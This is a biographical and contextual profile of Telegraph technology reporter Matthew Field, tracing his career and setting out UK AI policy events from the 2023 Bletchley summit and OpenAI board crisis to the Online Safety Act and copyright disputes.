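# Matthew Field's reporting on AI companies, AI safety and UK AI policy at The Telegraph

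## Matthew Field's career and beat

Matthew Field is a senior technology reporter at The Telegraph, a British national newspaper. He covers artificial intelligence, social media, the large American technology companies and British technology policy, among other subjects. Before covering AI, he wrote about local elections and law firms and reviewed gadgets. During his time at the paper, AI grew from a specialist topic into a matter of national policy. The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Labour took over AI policy when it won the general election in summer 2024.

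The Telegraph employs several technology journalists, and any of them might take a given AI story, so Field's beat alone does not show which stories he wrote. Better evidence comes from stories that carry his name or that an independent source credits to him by name. The earliest such stories on AI date from before he joined The Telegraph.

### Elections and law firms

The fullest account of Field's career comes from the Tonbridge Society, a school alumni body, which listed him among the experts for a networking event in London on 4 March 2026. The society gives only the name "Matthew", but there is little doubt that this is Field, because the employers it lists match signed articles and a notice of appointment that carry his full name. He studied English at the University of Bristol and took a master's degree in newspaper journalism at City, University of London. He then worked as a freelance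 journalist and covered local, regional and London mayoral elections. The society does not say which elections he covered or which outlets bought his work.

He next worked as a news reporter at Legal Business, a magazine about commercial law firms. His earlier articles there are undated, but several cover pay freezes and job cuts after the Brexit vote, which puts them in the second half of 2016. The roughly 35 dated articles run from 12 December 2016 to 9 May 2017. Most are short trade news about partners changing firms, who advised on which takeover, and the three-way merger of CMS, Olswang and Nabarro. A few are of wider interest, including a March 2017 report that the solicitors' regulator was closing its board meetings to the public and press, and the last dated piece, a long feature on mental health in City law firms.

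Two of these stories concern AI. The more substantial, Legal Business' *Money machines*, appeared on 13 February 2017. It described how the Serious Fraud Office, the British agency that prosecutes major fraud and bribery, was using software from RAVN Systems to read, interpret and summarise documents. Investigators had used the software in the bribery case against Rolls-Royce, which ended that January in a £671 million settlement under a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors suspend charges while a company keeps to agreed terms.

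Field based the story on the SFO's spending. The agency had paid RAVN £450,000 in the first half of the 2016/17 financial year, against £395,000 in the whole of the previous year, so the rate of spending had more than doubled. Over roughly the same six months it spent about £70,500 on the law firm Slaughter and May. The headline claim that spending on AI "tops Slaughters" is therefore correct, but the SFO spent about £450,000 on legal counsel altogether, roughly the same as on RAVN. The RAVN figure also included technical support for the agency's systems for searching electronic evidence, as Field noted in the article, so calling it all "spending on AI" is slightly generous.

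His other AI story, published on 8 March, was about Linklaters, a large City law firm. The firm had signed up Lloyds and RBS to software dealing with the rules that separate high-street banking from riskier business, and was developing two AI products of its own. Both stories treat AI as a tool that an institution buys or sells, and focus on who is paying for it. Neither is about the arguments over extinction and regulation that came to surround AI six years later.

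### Joining The Telegraph

According to the Tonbridge Society, Field had spent nine years at The Telegraph by March 2026, which means he joined in 2017. This is consistent with the last dated Legal Business article. He started on the technology desk, reviewing consumer technology.

His status in that first year is unclear. In 2018 Press Gazette, a trade publication for British journalists, reported his appointment to a new technology team at the paper. Tobitt's *Telegraph announces six new hires for technology team* called him "previously a freelance technology journalist" and counted him among the new hires, separately from staff moving from other desks. Talking Biz News, an American site about business journalism, described him in nearly the same words. He may have reviewed gadgets for The Telegraph as a freelance in 2017 and joined the staff in 2018, though neither outlet nor the society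 says this.

The Telegraph launched the new team, Technology Intelligence, in March 2018 (Roush, 2018, *The Telegraph launches tech section that includes U.S. reporters*). According to Roxhill Media, a company that sells a database of journalists to public relations firms, the idea came from the newspaper group's new chief executive, Nick Hugh, who had worked at Yahoo and thought that the mainstream British press covered technology badly. Allister Heath, the editor of The Sunday Telegraph, took charge of the team. Tobitt wrote in *The Telegraph aims to become UK’s ‘leading publisher of technology journalism’* that most of the coverage would be behind the paper's paywall, and that there would also be a daily page in the business section, a newsletter and a spoken briefing for Amazon's Echo speakers.

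Reports of the team's size vary, partly because some counted new posts and others counted the whole staff. Tobitt reported 12 new jobs. Digiday, a media trade publication, reported 15 new staff in London, Brussels, Silicon Valley, Taipei, Tel Aviv and Washington. Northcott, Roxhill's chief executive, put the planned team at 16, including six on the American west coast, in a write-up of a talk by The Telegraph's business editor, Ben Wright. The Silicon Valley office was the biggest foreign bureau The Telegraph had ever opened.

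AI had a modest place in the plan. InPublishing's *The Telegraph announces Technology Intelligence* listed five themes: companies, the political and social effects of technology, British start-ups, devices, and "development", which included AI, virtual and augmented reality, cyber security, driverless cars and cryptocurrency. AI was more prominent in Roxhill's account, which said the team would also write about how automation and AI were affecting society and how governments were responding.

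### From consumer technology to AI

Field initially covered consumer technology on the team, while Joseph Archer, who had come from The Sun, covered AI, robotics and medical technology. A staff list that Roxhill Media published after a panel discussion with two of the team's senior journalists gives Field's role as "US Tech Intelligence Reporter, covering consumer tech".

The list is undated but probably comes from autumn 2018. It names James Titcomb as Silicon Valley bureau chief, a post he had held since August 2018, according to Roush (2021), in *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor*. It also describes another reporter, Olivia Feld, as "starting in November". A later autumn would fit both facts, but by then the team would hardly have needed the panel's introduction.

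The "US" in his title is harder to explain. When The Telegraph announced the team, Tobitt named two reporters who were moving to San Francisco, Margi Murphy and Laurence Dodds, but not Field. Talking Biz News called him just a Technology Intelligence reporter. He may have gone to America later in the year or covered American companies from London, or Roxhill may have listed him under the wrong heading. Only Roxhill gives him the label, and that is not enough to show that he ever worked in the United States.

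He later moved on to covering the big technology companies and technology businesses generally, for both Technology Intelligence and the business desk. The Tonbridge Society gives his 2026 title as Senior Technology Reporter and says he covers social media, artificial intelligence, Big Tech, UK technology policy, online safety, and British start-ups and venture capital. It adds that he has reported on TikTok, Meta, Apple, Google, cyber security, the space sector, telecoms and smartphones.

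AI is one part of this wide beat. The society mentions Google and Meta, which both build large AI models, but no company whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A short profile for a networking event is not a full list of what he covers, and Field may well have supplied the wording himself. Still, the profile describes a general technology reporter whose work includes AI, and nothing in it suggests he is the paper's AI specialist.

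Field was a news reporter at Legal Business, then a Technology Intelligence reporter (sometimes with "US" in the title) and senior technology reporter at The Telegraph. None of these sources calls him an editor. Titcomb returned to London to become technology editor in June 2021.

### Two other journalists called Field

Two American journalists are easy to confuse with him, especially when a footnote or search result gives only a surname. One is Matt Field, an associate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine best known for covering nuclear danger. According to the Bulletin's *Matt Field*, he previously covered the White House, Congress and presidential campaigns for Japanese public television and has a journalism degree from Northwestern University.

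Hayden Field is more likely to be confused with Matthew Field, because AI is her whole beat. She is senior AI reporter at The Verge, an American technology site, and had covered AI for six years when SABEW, an American association of business journalists, published her biography for its 2026 conference. She moved to The Verge from CNBC in June 2025 (Roush, 2025, *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter*). At CNBC she wrote about Elon Musk's company xAI, an American inquiry into the big AI firms, and OpenAI employees' worries about donating their shares. A reference to "Field" on the inner workings of OpenAI could easily mean her.

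### Reports, analysis and opinion

A news report sets out what happened and what the people involved say about it, without the reporter's own verdict. An analysis explains why something happened or what may come of it, and its judgements should rest on evidence a reader can check. An opinion column argues for the writer's own view. The Telegraph promised all three under the Technology Intelligence name and, according to InPublishing, planned to commission the commentary specially. One journalist can write all three, so the kind of article matters more than the job title beneath the byline.

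In his story on the Serious Fraud Office, Field quoted Ben Denison, the agency's chief technology officer, who said that machine learning was "faster and more accurate than human review alone". Denison's agency had paid for the software and had every reason to defend the purchase. Field included no independent test of the claim and no critic of it, and a reader might fairly hold that against the article. But the quotation shows only that an official made the claim, not that Field believed software read documents better than lawyers did. Quoting a scientist who fears that AI will kill everyone, or a minister who thinks the fear overblown, likewise doesn't show that a reporter agrees.

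The choice of story is also weak evidence of a reporter's views, because reporters on a national paper do not choose their stories alone. At Technology Intelligence, according to Roxhill, there is a team news conference at 8.30 every morning, a meeting of desk heads at 11.30 and another conference at four. On the business desk, Northcott wrote, companies' stock exchange announcements set the agenda from seven o'clock, and the editors had picked the three or four biggest stories by ten. Reporters do pitch ideas, and a long run of articles on one subject would suggest an interest in it or good contacts, but it would not show which side of an argument the reporter took. Headlines are even weaker evidence, because editors commonly write them.

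The newspaper stated its opinions openly. Heath said that Technology Intelligence would campaign, "pressing for policies that unleash an entrepreneurial revolution", and Northcott noted that the business desk was "pro-business and markets". Such a policy may well influence which stories an editor wants and how much space they get, but it is the paper's policy, announced by executives and editors. Roxhill's notes from the panel discussion also include a prediction of kinds of intelligence "far beyond that of the human mind". Field was not on that panel; the speakers were Robin Pagnamenta, who ran the team, and the special correspondent Harry de Quetteville.

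### Some terms in AI policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Software like RAVN's, which did one kind of work on documents, doesn't qualify, however well it did that work. A model at the frontier in 2023 was far behind it by 2026, so a warning or rule about frontier AI applies to different systems depending on its date.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, so earlier articles use the old name.

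In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the extinction statement, which concerns AI and the risk of human extinction. It belongs to the field of AI safety, which is about preventing harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. This is different from online safety, which the Tonbridge Society lists among Field's subjects. In Britain, online safety usually means protecting people, especially children, from harmful material on websites and apps. The two overlap when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, but a reporter can cover online safety for years without writing about frontier AI.

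## Reporting in 2023: extinction warnings, the Bletchley Park summit and OpenAI's board crisis

The main independent accounts of AI policy in 2023 do not credit Matthew Field with any stories. They cover the extinction statement in May, the AI Safety Summit in November, and OpenAI's removal and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman, later that month. Field may have written about any of these, but without an attributed story it is unclear what he reported, whom he quoted or whether anyone disputed his reporting.

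The gap is only weak evidence that he wrote nothing. Histories of policy cite a handful of news stories at most. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on reporters at Politico, the Financial Times and Channel 4 News for the months around the summit, but not on Field. Newsletters link to far more articles but tend to leave out the bylines. *Data Policy Digest* (2023), which the campaign group Connected by Data published two weeks after the summit, includes a Telegraph story about a government chatbot for paying taxes and finding out about pensions, and names the newspaper but not the reporter.

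If readers find a 2023 story by Field, they can check it against official documents and what the people involved later disclosed. A reporter on deadline could easily have got details of any of the three events wrong.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

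The sentence contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date and no proposed law. Signing it meant agreeing that the risk deserves serious attention, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that AI will kill everyone. The press release also mentions misinformation and malicious use as immediate problems, so the organisers did not treat extinction as the only danger.

In March, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Elon Musk signed it, as did Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur whom the government soon put in charge of its AI taskforce. Unlike the letter, the May statement didn't ask companies to stop doing anything specific, which may be partly why the heads of three companies building frontier AI were willing to sign it.

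Those three had already met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting to 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and describes a discussion of safe development and the right approach to governance. Ritchie and colleagues add that the executives discussed how severe the risk to human existence was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI, but the companies' support for one in May 2023 gave later critics some reason to question how much influence the companies had over it.

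### The summit at Bletchley Park

The UK Government announced the summit on 7 June, the day before Sunak met President Biden at the White House. In March, ministers had said in a white paper that it was too early to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Sunak largely kept to that position. In a speech on 26 October he said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Both remarks reflected his policy, which was to have the state test the models while putting off any law.

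The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. On the first day the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges the existing uses and harms of AI before discussing frontier AI. They promised to identify risks of shared concern and build policies in response, but did not agree binding rules for AI companies. On the second day governments and companies set out a plan for testing models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead a report on the state of the science, and South Korea and France would host further summits.

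Accounts differ on the number of countries. Ritchie and colleagues count 27 in attendance and 29 signatories to the declaration, probably because the first figure excludes Britain, the host, and the second includes the European Union.

The invitation to China was the most contentious. Some Conservative MPs opposed it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. China attended and endorsed the declaration, as did the United States. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations, which is fair as long as "commitment" is not taken to mean an enforceable one.

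### Founding the AI Safety Institute

On the second day of the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind in the world. It grew out of an existing taskforce, for which the government had announced £100 million in the spring, partly to help Britain build and adopt its own AI models. In June the government appointed Hogarth as chair and moved the taskforce's work towards safety. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes him calling the field of AI safety "under-resourced", and says the taskforce would have the same freedom to act quickly as the government's Covid vaccine taskforce.

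The funding is another likely source of mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues give £100 million as the funding for both the taskforce and the institute, which suggests they shared one sum. Sunak's October speech included a further £100 million, but that was for using AI in healthcare and the life sciences, not for testing models.

The institute tested AI models so that sudden progress would not surprise the government, but it depended on companies for access to them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said he had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong but had found one that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Clark's view is useful because he had seen the tests first-hand, but his company also had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the people testing its models.

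Labour complained that testing was not enough. Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about grave national security risks and then declined to legislate. Kyle wanted binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models.

### Whose risks, and whose summit?

Other critics objected to the agenda and the guest list. Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress organised an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calling for communities, civil society and workers to have a voice. Connected by Data also brought 11 members of the public to the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, and they drew up seven recommendations. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London that week that also urged more attention to the near-term risks of AI.

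Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens, made the harshest version of this criticism. It argued that large technology companies profit when governments worry about future catastrophes instead of the harm existing products do, and it traced links between the taskforce and the industry. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021.

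It was reasonable to ask about these connections, and the department responsible did not answer The Citizens' questions. But the article gives no example of a decision that the connections changed, and it treats the belief that advanced AI is dangerous as a conflict of interest in itself. The Citizens was not neutral either, since it hosted a rival "People's AI Summit" that week. Anthropic hired Clifford in September 2026, which makes the worry about close ties look more reasonable in hindsight but is not evidence about what he did in 2023.

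Those who thought the summit a success mostly judged it as diplomacy. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, was cautious beforehand. His *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* mentions complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden" focus, but credits Sunak with attempting to lead. *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, which Gill wrote after the event, calls it a success because Harris, the heads of the main AI companies and the president of the European Commission attended, and because Sunak had apparently withstood the row over China, though Gill doubted that voters would notice.

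The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) went further and called the summit "something of a coup" for Sunak, because few people would have expected the world to let Britain lead on AI a few years after the Brexit crisis. It also argued that the early internet's designers had not planned for security, and that a discussion like the one at Bletchley might help to avoid the same mistake with AI.

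Both sides could be right, because the Chinese and American governments' signing the same document doesn't show that it dealt with the right risks. The official records support a moderate form of the criticism. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK Government's summary of the first day's discussions, describes an opening roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI and lists participants from civil society and academia as well as governments and companies. Civil society did take part, so the fair complaint is that its part was too small. MPs also questioned the organisers in public on 8 November, putting about a hundred questions to Clifford and a senior official at the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) session.

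### OpenAI fires and rehires Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, with no obligation to make money for investors. It said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back, and two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had agreed to leave the board.

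Reporters had to guess at the board's motives because it had explained so little. Dunn (2023), in *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests*, published in the New Statesman the day after the deal, described the directors as driven by "a moral rather than a financial code" and thought the affair had revealed who was really in control of the company. Dunn was surely right about control, since the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The directors' motives were harder to judge. Toner said at the time, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts, that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company effectively.

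Toner explained herself much more fully in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to get her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked.

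OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found the decision was not driven by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner had lost her seat and Taylor was defending the company, so both had an interest in how the events were described. But the review also attributed the decision to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, which is close to what Toner had been saying since November. Neither account supports the popular early theory that the directors had seen an alarming advance in AI and panicked. Toner did say that safety was one of the subjects on which the board could not rely on what Altman told it.

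## Reporting from 2024 to 2026: UK policy and the AI companies in Britain

The only story attributed to Field from 2024 to 2026 is about online safety, not AI. A full-time reporter writes far more than one article in three years, so it is weak evidence of what else he covered. The story does concern Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary when Labour won the 2024 election and was very important to AI policy.

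### The technology secretary under fire

The Telegraph published the story on 31 July 2025 under the headline "The online stunt that shows how Britain's Tech Secretary is under fire". It appeared during a row over the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that makes websites and apps responsible for protecting their users. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, had promised to repeal the Act. According to LBC's *Minister accuses Farage of being on side of ‘pornographers’* (2025), Kyle said on 29 July that this put Farage on the side of "extreme pornographers" and of Jimmy Savile, the late television presenter and child abuser. Farage called the comments "disgusting" and asked for an apology. Kyle refused and repeated that anyone who wanted to overturn the Act was on the side of predators.

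There is good evidence for the headline's main claim. More than half a million people had signed a petition to repeal the Act, and American politicians and technology entrepreneurs had also criticised it. Rentoul, in *By likening Nigel Farage to Jimmy Savile*, a column for The Independent, called Kyle one of the most promising members of the cabinet but said his remark had handed Reform "a free gift". Rentoul was objecting to the insult, though, rather than to the Act.

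Field's article also included a defence of the Act, which Muffett quotes in a short blog post, *Tech Secretary Peter Kyle under fire*. According to the passage, the laws have "nothing to do with censorship or policing adults" who want legal material, and opponents are "playing politics with child safety". Muffett took these to be Kyle's words and replied that a law can affect adults even if it has nothing to do with them. That is a fair point, since a website can't keep children out without checking adults' ages too.

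Petley (2025), in *The Press and the Online Safety Act, Part Two*, criticised The Telegraph's coverage of online regulation. He accused the paper of repeatedly quoting Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman who opposed British and European online rules, without challenging him. He also described "something of a symbiotic relationship" between Jordan and the paper, which had published emails that Jordan's committee had obtained. Petley's complaint was about the newspaper, and it would be unfair to hold it against Field without an example from his own work. The passage that Muffett quotes shows that Field gave readers the case for the Act, but it doesn't show how he treated the case against it.

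In August, Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, complained to Downing Street about the Act and Kyle, and the US State Department criticised the Act in its annual human rights report. On 5 September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved Kyle to the business department, and Liz Kendall became technology secretary. The row may have contributed to the move, but Kyle stayed in the cabinet until July 2026, when Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, dismissed him.

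### Labour's AI policy

Online safety and AI policy overlap in places. By early 2025 it was illegal to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, but not yet to create them. Ritchie and colleagues found it unclear which regulator, if any, should deal with AI-generated political propaganda. But most of the AI work in Kyle's department had little to do with the Act.

In February 2024, while still in opposition, Kyle said that Labour would scrap the voluntary testing agreement between AI companies and the government and require the companies by law to share their test results. The party's manifesto that summer also called for binding rules, as he had in 2023. A year later the government had still not passed such a law. Ritchie and colleagues supported one, arguing that developers understand their models better than their customers do and can fix faults at the source. They also took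 seriously the risk that companies would leave a market as small as Britain's if it imposed rules they did not already follow. They therefore proposed basing the law on promises that companies had made elsewhere, and perhaps keeping the AI Security Institute separate from the regulator so that companies would continue to cooperate with the institute.

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The government said the change reflected a focus on AI risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A year later the institute was still testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models under agreements with the companies, much like those Kyle had promised to replace. Burnham moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026, when he abolished the technology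 department.

### The copyright dispute

The copyright dispute was about whether AI companies could train their models on books, music, journalism and other protected work without permission. Under British law they probably needed a licence from each owner unless an exemption applied. In 2024 the government proposed an exemption that would let companies copy a work for training unless its owner opted out. In return, the companies would have to disclose more about their training data.

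The companies had a practical case, because a large model learns from too many works to license individually. Ministers wanted to support both industries, and had to consider that a company could train its model in a country with looser rules and still sell it in Britain. Strict rules on training in Britain might therefore drive AI work abroad without protecting British artists.

Writers, musicians and other creators replied that it should not be up to them to stop companies from using their work. Baroness Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed making any AI model marketed in Britain comply with British copyright law, wherever the company had trained it. The Lords voted several times in 2025 to add her amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Commons rejected it each time, and the Lords eventually gave way so that the bill could pass.

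The creators did better later, when the government abandoned the opt-out plan. Ritchie and colleagues suggested that a system for licensing works in bulk could help, since it would pay owners and spare companies millions of separate negotiations. But they doubted that licensing or greater openness about training data would settle the dispute, because many creators also feared that AI would take their jobs.

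Newspapers also own copyright, so The Telegraph had a financial interest in the outcome. Readers should bear this in mind when reading any article it published on the subject, whoever wrote it.

### The AI companies

None of the stories attributed to Field from these years is about Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, or about the disputes over AI safety in autumn 2026. Jim Norton, not Field, wrote The Telegraph's 19 November 2026 article about Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder from Brighton, headlined "The British creative writing graduate who's now worth £15bn".

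Hayden Field, not Matthew Field, wrote The Verge's March 2026 report on the launch of the Anthropic Institute, a think tank that Clark leads.
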